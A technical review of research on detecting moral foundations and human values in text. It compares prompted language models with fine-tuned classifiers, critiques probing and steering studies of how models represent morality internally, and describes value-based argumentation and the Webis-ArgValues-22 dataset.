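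The wording of the prompt strongly affects performance. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that asking GPT-4o mini about all five foundations at once, rather than one at a time, raised F1 on the Reddit corpus from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses its answers about some foundations to classify the others. To test this, they went back to asking about one foundation at a time, but included the model's earlier answers for the other four in the prompt. The scores rose about as much as when they asked about all five together. This fits their explanation, although the scores may also have risen because the prompt named the alternative foundations.

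Mformer still did better than the prompted model on the collections that supplied its training texts, but the prompted model was usually better on new collections. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on up to 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. Fine-tuning on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse on new collections than prompting alone. With 30,000 examples it usually beat Mformer, but the prompted model was still the best of the methods compared in 12 of 20 cases (five foundations in four collections). Fine-tuning seems to have taught GPT-4o mini the habits of particular annotators as well as the foundations.

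### Why one model misses 65% of sanctity or only 8%

Two papers that Skórski and Landowska published a month apart in 2025 appear to contradict each other. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* concludes that language models miss much of the moral content in a text, while *Beyond Human Judgment* concludes that the models miss far less than human annotators do. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Twitter corpus. In the table, "missed" is the share of tweets with a foundation that Claude failed to label, and "false alarms" is the share of tweets without the foundation that Claude labelled as having it.

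| Foundation | Missed, *The Moral Gap* | Missed, *Beyond Human Judgment* | False alarms, *The Moral Gap* | False alarms, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 58.3% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 25.3% |
| Care | 25.4% | 7.2% | 33.9% | 35.8% |
| Fairness | 32.2% | 9.3% | 19.7% | 25.8% |
| Loyalty | 67.6% | 20.1% | 8.3% | 18.7% |
| Sanctity | 64.6% | 7.8% | 9.5% | 12.2% |

The papers differ mainly in how they define the right answer. *The Moral Gap* counts a foundation as present if any annotator marked it. If one of four annotators marked loyalty in a tweet and Claude did not, that counts as a miss for Claude.

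*Beyond Human Judgment* instead estimates the right answer from how reliable each annotator seems to be. It assumes that every tweet has a true label that nobody observes directly, and that each annotator has a certain rate of misses and false alarms. A program then looks for the true labels and error rates that best explain all the answers together. For one tweet, the calculation is:

probability that the label applies ∝ how common the label is × the probability of each annotator's answer if it applies

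Suppose that 30% of tweets express care, and that three annotators each have the average error rates the paper reports for care on Twitter, missing it in 50.3% of the tweets that express it and marking it in 6.9% of those that don't. If only one of them marks care in a tweet, the probability that the tweet expresses it is about 47%. The any-annotator rule would count care as present, while a majority vote would count it as absent.

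The program also treats the language model as an additional annotator, so Claude's answers help determine the labels used to score it. With the error rates in the table, a "yes" from Claude would raise the probability in this example from 47% to 70%, and a "no" would lower it to 9%. Claude's answer can therefore determine which label counts as correct on disputed tweets. Human annotators influence the labels too, but each of them read only some of the tweets. Estimating the labels from the human answers alone and then scoring Claude against them would be fairer.

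For this reason, the paper's comparison with humans probably makes the models look better than they are. On average, the three models it tested on every corpus (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) missed 19.4% of foundations, while human annotators missed 52.7%. When a foundation was absent, the models wrongly labeled it as present 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the annotators. The paper ranks annotators by balanced accuracy, which gives these two error rates equal weight. But most texts lack any given foundation, so a small difference in false alarm rates can mean many more wrong labels. If 30% of tweets express care, 47% of the tweets that Claude labels as care would be false alarms, compared with 24% for the average annotator.

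Skórski and Landowska asked an independent expert about posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert judged the models right in most cases. Some of their examples are less convincing. In one, a Reddit user criticises a therapist for telling a friend something about a patient, and Claude labels the comment with all five foundations, including sanctity, because it supposedly treats confidentiality as sacred. The user calls the behaviour immoral and disrespectful but doesn't mention anything sacred, and by this standard almost any strong objection to breaking a rule would count as sanctity.

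### Language models against fine-tuned classifiers

*Beyond Human Judgment* did not test any fine-tuned classifiers, but *The Moral Gap* compared several language models with a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The table shows average F1 over the five foundations, calculated from the paper's results, for DeBERTa and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models overall.

| Detector | Tweets | Reddit comments |
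|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on the same platform | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa trained on the other platform | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, detailed prompt | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Skórski and Landowska conclude that fine-tuning remains superior. This is true when DeBERTa has trained on texts from the same platform, but otherwise its lead over Claude is small, and on Twitter it disappears when Claude is given the detailed prompt. But with that prompt, Claude also found at least one foundation in 64% of the tweets in which no annotator had seen any, up from 32%.

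Even DeBERTa's small lead may be partly due to thresholds. The language models only answered yes or no, while DeBERTa produced scores, so the researchers could choose the cut-off. They seem to have used more than one. For authority on Twitter, they report that DeBERTa found 74% of the cases and missed 17%, and no single threshold could give both figures. If they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set, DeBERTa's reported F1 is too high.

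The any-annotator rule puts the language models at a further disadvantage. A fine-tuned model can learn how readily annotators in a corpus apply each label, including labels that only one of them would choose, but a short prompt doesn't give a language model this information.

### CHARM

In September 2026, Huixiang Fu and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu introduced CHARM, the most recent of these detectors, in *Less Is Moral*. They base it on Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, and train it in two stages.

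In the first stage, CHARM learns to detect the five foundations. It trains on 30% of the training texts in the Twitter, Reddit and news collections, plus MFTCXplain, a set of 3,245 tweets in four languages. Fu and Rizoiu leave Llama's parameters unchanged and train a small add-on about 0.56% the size of the full model.

In the second stage, they freeze this part and use only MFTCXplain. Its annotators also labelled virtues, vices and hate speech, and marked the words that justified their labels. CHARM learns to predict which words people would mark and weights those words more heavily in its summary of the text. It then adds seven scores from a dictionary based on Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that explains morality through kinds of cooperation such as helping family, returning favours and respecting property. Finally, it estimates the probability of hate speech and uses that estimate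 to adjust the summary before predicting virtues and vices.

The table shows average AUC on four collections that none of the fine-tuned models were trained on. The figures for the other detectors come from Chen and colleagues.

| Detector | Debate arguments | Everyday rules | Chatbot rules | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralBERT | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mformer | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
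| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| CHARM | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

CHARM beats Mformer and MoralBERT on every new dataset in both AUC and F1. Fu and Rizoiu claim that it beats all the supervised baselines, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini did better on the vignettes and equally well on the chatbot rules. CHARM's lead over Mformer on the debate arguments is too small to be good evidence that it is better there. Its F1 is 0.54 and Mformer's is 0.51, but CHARM's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.079 across five splits of the data.

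The fifth new dataset consists of Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese, on which CHARM scored 0.82 and Mformer 0.62. But CHARM's training data included Portuguese tweets, while Mformer was trained on English texts, so this result is weak evidence of which model detects moral foundations better. MFTCXplain is not a fair test either, since CHARM was the only one of these models trained on part of it.

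It's unclear how much the psychological theory contributes. Fu and Rizoiu report that removing the cooperation scores lowers F1 on all four collections in the table, and they conclude that these scores help CHARM generalise. But while removing them also lowered AUC on the debate arguments (from 0.87 to 0.80) and the vignettes (from 0.89 to 0.82), it raised AUC by 0.02 on both sets of rules. CHARM therefore ranked the rules slightly better without the cooperation scores, and the drop in F1 there probably came from thresholds that no longer suited CHARM's output scores.

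Another result suggests that CHARM's training may be unstable. When Fu and Rizoiu left the Reddit comments out of the training data, CHARM's AUC on tweets fell from 0.87 to 0.66, even though the data still included tweets. Its AUC on the vignettes fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

### Choosing a detector in late 2026

For tweets, Reddit comments and similar texts, a fine-tuned classifier such as Mformer or CHARM is still a good choice. For other kinds of text, the published results slightly favour prompting and probably understate its advantage. *Less Is Moral* prompted GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-32B, both from 2024, and the other studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current language models are much more capable, although even a perfect reader could not predict which labels a single annotator happened to choose.

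The language models may have seen the test texts during training, which is one reason to treat these results with caution. The vignettes have been public since 2015, and a model trained on the original article would have seen which foundation each one violates. This could have helped CHARM as well as GPT-4o mini, since Llama was also trained on large amounts of public text. The vignettes are also unusually easy to classify, because psychologists wrote each one to violate a single foundation. Texts written after a model's training ended would make a better test.

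Cost is a weaker reason to avoid prompting than *Less Is Moral* suggests. It puts the price of GPT-4o mini at about $0.066 per 1,000 input tokens (word fragments), but Skórski and Landowska list it as $0.15 per million. The first figure is about 440 times higher and may be the cost of 1,000 texts, not 1,000 tokens.

With any detector, researchers need some labelled texts of their own to set thresholds and measure errors, and rare foundations require a large sample. To check CHARM's labels for COVID-19 tweets, Fu and Rizoiu had three people label 100 of the tweets without seeing its predictions. CHARM's AUC for fairness was 0.95, but only two of the 100 tweets were labelled as fairness.

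## How large language models represent moral foundations internally

A large language model can label moral foundations in a text without training on labelled examples, so it must already have learned something that helps to tell them apart. To find out what it has learned, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They need open-weight models for this, whose parameters anyone can download.

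### Probes and directions

The main tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2. The model has 16 layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of 2,048 numbers. Averaging these lists over a sentence gives one list, *h*, from which the probe computes a score:

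score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₄₈*h*₂₀₄₈ + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until moral sentences get positive scores and neutral ones get negative scores. The language model itself doesn't change.

Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes per layer, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and was tested on eight more pairs. At its best layer, every probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly. But the test is small, and the task is easy. A classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains gets 86% on the same collection of pairs, according to Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026).

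The new paper therefore focuses more on the weights than on the accuracy. A probe's weights define a direction in the 2,048-dimensional space of activations, and moving an activation in that direction raises the probe's score fastest. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. If the care and fairness directions have a cosine of 1, the two probes detect the same thing. If the cosine is 0, moving an activation along the care direction leaves the fairness score unchanged. With a cosine of 0.26, moving it one unit along the care direction also moves it 0.26 units along the fairness direction. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05.

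These are the cosines at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average cosine similarity between the directions is 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The directions have something in common, but they have not merged into a single detector of moral content. A larger OLMo model and one with a different architecture gave similar results.

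### What the directions have in common

To check whether any six probes would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine similarity was 0.013. It rose to 0.53 when all six probes used the same 40 neutral sentences, instead of a matched neutral sentence for each example, because every probe had learned to recognise those 40 sentences.

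Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the common component is specific to morality relative to these non-moral concepts, but acknowledges that it may reflect emotional charge rather than morality. The comparison is weak because there is no reason to expect tense and topic to have much in common, whereas betrayal, cheating and cruelty are all unpleasant things that people do to each other. Six kinds of non-moral misfortune, such as illness, bad weather and lost luggage, would make a better comparison.

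It is also unclear how far each direction represents its foundation rather than the sentences used to find it. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in the larger OLMo model from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, and compared them with the directions from the original sentences. The cosine between the two directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Reblitz-Richardson treats this as support because all six cosines are positive. But directions for different foundations within the same dataset were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 for the original sentences and at least 0.42 for the vignettes. The comparison is not quite fair, because five vignettes give a noisy direction and a shared set of neutral sentences inflates the cosines within each dataset. Still, the two authority directions are too dissimilar to be good evidence of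 a general representation of authority.

### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 dilemmas.

If the model represented a dilemma between care and authority purely as a mixture of the two, the dilemma's direction would lie entirely in the plane that contains the care and authority directions. The share of the direction that lies in the plane is the squared length of its projection onto the plane. Across pairs of foundations, this share averaged 11.8% at each pair's best layer, compared with 4.4% for planes of two foundations that the dilemma did not involve.

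The paper interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral conflict itself. A more mundane explanation is that it reflects style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. The paper itself suggests that differences in style account for much of the remainder. The 11.8% is also modest, because it means a dilemma is about as close to its own two foundations as a single foundation is to any two others. If three foundation directions all have cosines of *c* with each other, the share of one that lies in the plane of the other two is 2*c*²/(1 + *c*), or about 11% for *c* = 0.26.

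### Individualizing and binding foundations

Moral Foundations Theory sorts the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. The grouping matters in political psychology, where binding concerns are associated with conservatism. If language models had learned this grouping, their internal directions for foundations in the same group should be more similar than those for foundations in different groups.

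Reblitz-Richardson put liberty in the individualizing group and subtracted the average cosine between groups from the average cosine within them. At layer 7 the difference was only 0.005. To judge whether this could be due to chance, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the difference for every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three.

There are only ten such divisions, so even if the theory's grouping had come first, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten. Researchers usually require less than one in twenty, so the test could never have given a significant result in the theory's favour. Using more sentences would not have helped, because the number of foundations fixes the number of divisions. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, and keeping both in the individualizing group, would give 35 divisions and make a significant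 result possible.

The theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth in OLMo-2 1B. This counts somewhat against the grouping, but less than the paper's result suggests, because much of the low ranking is due to liberty. Liberty is closer to loyalty and authority than to care and fairness, perhaps because texts about oppression tend to mention rulers and groups. Without liberty, the published cosines for layer 7 average 0.28 within the theory's groups and 0.24 between them. The theory's grouping then ranks second among the ten ways of dividing five foundations into a pair and a trio, at both layer 7 and layer 15. The top-ranked division at both layers puts care with sanctity, and fairness with loyalty and authority.

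### Fourteen larger models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were further trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared average activations instead of training probes. For each foundation, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios that violate it, and subtracted the average over about 200 that break only a social convention. The convention-breaking scenarios are a better contrast than neutral sentences because, like the moral violations, they describe behaviour that people might object to.

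They then tested the directions on comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, measuring how far each comment's activation lay along each direction. In all seven base models, comments about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction than non-moral comments, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the layer that best separated the Reddit comments. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers.

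Yu and colleagues did not find the individualizing and binding groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, which agrees with the cosines from OLMo-2 1B. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14, and sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12. The researchers note that the two groups are not stable across human cultures, so a model could learn a great deal about human morality without reproducing them.

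They also argue that the separate directions support moral pluralism over Schein and Gray's theory that all morality comes down to harm, but this doesn't follow. A story about mocking a stranger and one about defying a teacher differ in their words and settings, so a language model would represent them differently even if people condemned both because they perceive harm. Schein and Gray's theory also allows for different kinds of harm. In an appendix, they are more careful and warn against reading the distances between foundations as a direct test of Moral Foundations Theory.

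### Changing a direction to change the output

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites experiments in which probes found linguistic properties that a model did not need for its task. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Yu and colleagues did this by steering. They took the activation at the end of a questionnaire item and added a small amount of a foundation's direction:

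new activation = old activation + ρ × (typical length of an activation) × direction

They varied ρ from −0.2 to 0.2 and calculated each model's average rating from the probabilities it gave to the answers 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly linearly with ρ. The effects were often small. The instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 1.42, so raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 increased its rating by about 0.28 points. The base version of Mistral had a slope of 0.13, so the same change increased its rating by less than 0.03 points. General knowledge scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

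The 68 successes are less convincing than they look. Almost any small change to a network has a roughly linear effect, and the researchers searched every layer for the one with the strongest effect of the predicted sign. A random direction might often pass this test at some layer, but they did not test any random directions. A direction that made the model give higher ratings to everything would also pass, because they scored only the foundation that matched the direction.

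A second experiment avoids the problem with high ratings. The researchers steered the models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz values, then subtracted each model's average rating. In theory, universalism and benevolence should rise, and tradition and conformity should fall. Across these four values and the two broader groups they belong to, 64 of 84 changes were in the predicted direction, against about 42 expected by chance. The results varied greatly between models. All six predictions were correct in four models, and none were in the base version of Mistral. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

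So some of the directions probably affect the answers models give about values. But these experiments measured how a model answers questions about itself, which may depend on different information from what it uses to recognise moral rhetoric in someone else's writing.

Reblitz-Richardson ran similar checks on the larger OLMo model. Removing a foundation's direction affected the model's text about that foundation more than its text about the others. Reblitz-Richardson calls these results preliminary because the study did not compare them with the effects of random directions.

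### Controls for words and unused information

The oldest control tests whether a probe is too flexible. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If both are high, the probe may have memorised its examples. But a selective probe can still rely on topic words, because the activations do contain information about them.

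Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper used 200 harder pairs to test whether a model represents more than single words. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The four types of pair shared almost no key words. A probe trained on three types scored 85% on the fourth, while a classifier that uses only the words scored 60%.

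This is good evidence that the probe did not depend on particular words, though the word classifier was a weak baseline. It has no information about words it hasn't seen, whereas a probe could use the negative sentiment that "humiliate" and "hurt" share. Sentiment is a harder way to explain results on pairs like the one about the loaf, since "hungry" is the less pleasant word but makes the gift more admirable. The probe scored at least 80% on every type, so the model seems to combine the meanings of words to some extent. However, the experiment tested good and bad conduct in general, not the differences between foundations.

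The usual way to test whether a model uses the information it encodes is to remove that information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the steps: check that the information is present, remove it, check that performance falls more than it does after removing the same amount of random information, and confirm that putting the information back restores performance.

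*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) has the most thorough controls for moral content. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard (comforting or mocking a crying child), in another kind of norm (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), or only in how good a thing is. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed each phrase, followed by "is morally" or just "is".

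They focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model they had picked out the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral judgments. On the new pairs, these heads were just as important for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling them removed 23% of a typical model's preference for the better version of a moral pair, and 28% for the other norms. On 400 moral scenarios from another source, disabling them removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models therefore use these heads for evaluation in general, not just for moral judgments.

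Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activations. The features that had seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about wrongdoing, and barely active for moral phrases without the word.

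Some of the features closest to Yu and colleagues' directions also seem to represent topics more than moral concerns. One feature for authority responds to job titles containing "assistant", and one for fairness responds to discussions of the quality of scientific studies.

A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from it. In the clearest example, a probe identified which of the five standards a phrase involved 83% of the time from the output of the ten important heads. Another probe did equally well with the output of ten random heads, although disabling random heads barely affected the models' judgments.

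The models make some use of information about the kind of norm. Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction associated with words such as "morality" and "ethics" in eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

These controls separate morality from other norms but don't separate one foundation from another. To do that, researchers could remove the direction they call "care" while a model labels Reddit comments, and check whether this worsens its care labels more than its fairness labels, and more than removing a random direction does. None of these studies did this, so we don't yet know whether a model relies on that direction when it labels a comment "care".

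## Asking "Why is that good?": the first dataset of human values behind arguments

Two people can agree about everything a policy would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they rank values differently. Computer scientists have had a formal theory of such disagreements since the early 2000s, but using it requires knowing which value each argument promotes. The first dataset of values behind arguments was a step towards identifying these values automatically.

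### How an audience's values decide between arguments

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Trevor Bench-Capon (2003) gives the example of a debate about taxes. Some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may accept that each policy would have its intended effect and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, so neither side can prove the other wrong.

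Bench-Capon starts from an earlier framework that consists of a set of arguments and the attacks between them. He adds a list of values, assigns one value to each argument, and defines an audience by how it ranks the values. He can then distinguish an attack from a successful attack, which he calls a defeat:

argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's

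The two arguments about taxes attack each other, since a government can't both raise and lower the same tax. Their fate depends on the audience:

| Audience's ranking | "Raise taxes" defeats "lower taxes" | "Lower taxes" defeats "raise taxes" | Argument accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality above enterprise | Yes | No | Raise taxes |
| Enterprise above equality | No | Yes | Lower taxes |

If an audience has no preference between equality and enterprise, each argument defeats the other and the framework gives no reason to choose.

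Audiences with opposite rankings can still reach the same conclusion. In another of Bench-Capon's examples, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. The argument that he may do this to save his life promotes the value of life. A second argument, that he has infringed Carla's property rights, attacks the first and promotes the value of property. A third argument, that Hal respects Carla's property if he compensates her, attacks the second. People who rank life above property can reject the second argument on that basis alone. Those who rank property above life also reject it, because the third argument defeats it. Both audiences therefore accept that Hal may take the insulin and should compensate Carla.

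Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest, so audiences can't use their other values to dismiss facts. If Carla has plenty of insulin at home, someone who objects that Hal endangered her life has to give up the objection, however highly they value life.

Bench-Capon assigned the values in these examples himself. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots*, complain that papers applying such frameworks to specific cases don't explain where the values come from. Assigning the wrong value can lead to a wrong prediction. If an audience thinks of higher taxes mainly as a way to pay off the national debt, we can't predict from its ranking of equality and enterprise whether it will support them. The frameworks also restrict each argument to one value, but *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple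 values* generalises the theory to allow several.

### Moral foundations in online debates

Moral foundations are one possible source of values for arguments. In *Exploring Morality in Argumentation*, Kobbe, Rehbein and colleagues (2020) hoped that these foundations would help distinguish arguments for the same position. For example, one opponent of legal prostitution may appeal to care by calling it a form of violence against women, while another may appeal to purity by objecting that it spreads disease.

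Two of the researchers labelled 320 arguments on 16 topics from two debate websites. They merged virtues and vices, because it is often unclear which of the two a sentence like "I could never hurt you" expresses. They still disagreed often:

| Foundation | Arguments both labelled | Arguments only one labelled | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 60 | 73 | 0.459 |
| Fairness | 16 | 37 | 0.400 |
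| Loyalty | 10 | 16 | 0.530 |
| Authority | 12 | 34 | 0.356 |
| Purity | 13 | 50 | 0.255 |

At least one annotator saw purity in 63 arguments, but the annotators agreed on only 13 of these. Kobbe and colleagues acknowledge that such low agreement casts doubt on any findings based on the labels.

They also trained BERT on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and tested it on the 320 arguments, counting a foundation as present if either researcher had chosen it. BERT's average F1 was 0.31. Based on the counts in the table, a program that gave every argument all five labels would have averaged 0.32. BERT beat this baseline only on fairness (0.52 against 0.28). Mformer later did better on debate arguments, so the labels alone don't explain BERT's low scores.

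To improve agreement, Kobbe and colleagues proposed that annotators start from words that can have a moral meaning, decide whether each has that meaning in context, and then mark who is the victim or the betrayer. They recognised that this might miss moral judgments that an argument leaves implicit. Two years later, Kiesel and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach and focused mainly on implicit values. They thought agreement had been low because the foundations were vague, and expected more specific values to help.

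### Fifty-four values and one question

Kiesel and colleagues released their dataset as *Webis-ArgValues-22* (2022). Each of its 5,270 arguments consists of a conclusion, a premise and a stance, which is whether the premise is for or against the conclusion. In one example, the conclusion is that we should adopt an austerity regime, the stance is in favour, and the premise is that austerity will help to reduce the country's deficit. According to the annotators, the values behind this argument are having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible.

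Each of the 54 values begins with "be" or "have", so that it fits into a sentence about what is good. The values belong to 20 categories: the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory and a new one for objectivity. Here are five of them:

| Value category | Values |
|---|---|
| Security: personal | Have a sense of belonging, have good health, have no debts, be neat and tidy, have a comfortable life |
| Security: societal | Have a safe country, have a stable society |
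| Conformity: rules | Be compliant, be self-disciplined, be behaving properly |
| Universalism: concern | Have equality, be just, have a world at peace |
| Hedonism | Have pleasure |

Almost all the arguments are American. Kiesel and colleagues took 5,020 from an existing collection, keeping only those that people had rated as reasonably good. They gathered the other 250 themselves, taking 100 from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, 100 from an Indian blog that prepares readers for group discussions, and 50 from editorials on the news platform African Arguments.

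Annotators were shown each argument as something a person was saying. For each value in turn, they answered the question "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" In the austerity example, they decided whether the speaker might reply that it is good to have no debts, then whether the speaker might reply that it is good to have pleasure, and so on through the list.

Three annotators answered all 54 questions for every argument, about 850,000 answers in total. They took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per value, including the time to read the argument. They were told that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid choosing more than ten. The published frequencies imply an average of 4.3 values per American argument. The instructions probably influenced this average, so it isn't good evidence of how many values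 people usually rely on in an argument.

A typical value applies to about 8% of arguments. At that frequency, the average alpha of 0.49 means that when one annotator assigns a value to an argument, another assigns it too about 53% of the time (0.08 + 0.49 × 0.92). Kiesel and colleagues think most of the disagreement came from handling 54 values at once, which led annotators to confuse some of them. They suggest training future annotators on the arguments that caused the most disagreement.

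The five foundations in the earlier study had an average alpha of 0.40, so agreement on values was somewhat higher. This only weakly supports the idea that specific values are easier to recognise than foundations, because the two studies used different arguments, annotators and questions.

### What BERT could identify

Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT on the American arguments and tested it on arguments about seven conclusions absent from the training data. They compared it with a support vector machine, an older, simpler kind of classifier, and with a program that assigns every value to every argument. The table shows macro F1 at three levels of detail.

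| Labels | BERT | Support vector machine | Yes to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 20 value categories | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Four broad groups | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

BERT's lead over the always-yes program was statistically significant for the values (p = 0.001) but not for the categories (p = 0.117). Four groups are too few for a test. The researchers compared scores across labels, but all the scores came from the same seven debates, so even the significant result can't show how much BERT's lead would change with seven other debates.

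For the individual values, BERT had an average precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.19, so it was often wrong about the values it assigned and missed most of those it should have assigned. Kiesel and colleagues consider the precision clearly too low for practical use. BERT's accuracy of 0.92 is no better than that of a program that never assigns a value.

For Schwartz's four broad groups, such as conservation, BERT had a lower F1 than the always-yes program, but it may still have learned something about them. The average group applies to 60% of the test arguments, so always answering yes gives a high F1. BERT made the right decision 67% of the time, compared with 60% for the always-yes program.

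BERT gained little from having only four labels to learn, which surprised Kiesel and colleagues. One likely reason is that the values in a broad group don't share a vocabulary. Conservation, for example, covers national security, obeying rules and religious tradition, which people discuss in quite different words.

BERT scored much higher on some values than on average. Its F1 was 0.81 for having good health and 0.78 for personal security, the category that includes health. It also reached at least 0.5 for four other categories, including achievement and universalism: concern. Scores tended to be higher for common values. Kiesel and colleagues suggest that rare values have too few training examples, or that people have developed a richer vocabulary for the common ones. Health probably benefits from both, since it applies to 12% of the American arguments and people rarely argue about it without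 mentioning illness, medicine or safety. Its high score may therefore show that BERT can recognise the topic rather than work out which value would justify a premise.

The researchers later enlarged the dataset for the ValueEval competitions, in which other teams tried to improve on these results.

### Arguments from Africa, China and India

Kiesel and colleagues tested the same BERT model on the African, Chinese and Indian arguments, without further training, to find out whether it would work on arguments from other places. In each cell of the table, the first number is BERT's macro F1 and the second is the score for answering yes to everything.

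| Source | Values | 20 categories | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (50 arguments) | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| China (100) | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| India (100) | 0.30 / 0.12 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| US (503 test arguments) | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.75 |

BERT did at least as well on the 20 categories in the other three sources as in the American one, which is encouraging for a model trained on arguments from a single country. With all four sources combined, its lead over the always-yes program was significant for both values and categories (p < 0.001). Kiesel and colleagues suggest that the Indian arguments were easiest because an editor had worked on them.

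The samples are very small, however. About 28% of the values don't occur in the average non-American sample, and a value with a frequency of 2% in the African sample applies to one argument. The combined test also counts the same category up to four times, once for each source, although a category that is easy in one source is probably easy in the others.

The annotators are a bigger limitation. Kiesel and colleagues recruited only people located in the US, to ensure good English, and translated the Chinese arguments for them. The test therefore shows that BERT can partly predict how people in the US interpret arguments from Africa, China and India. Readers in those places might see different values. Kiesel and colleagues warn that annotators may misinterpret the values in a text by someone from another culture, and they don't present any of the four samples as representative.

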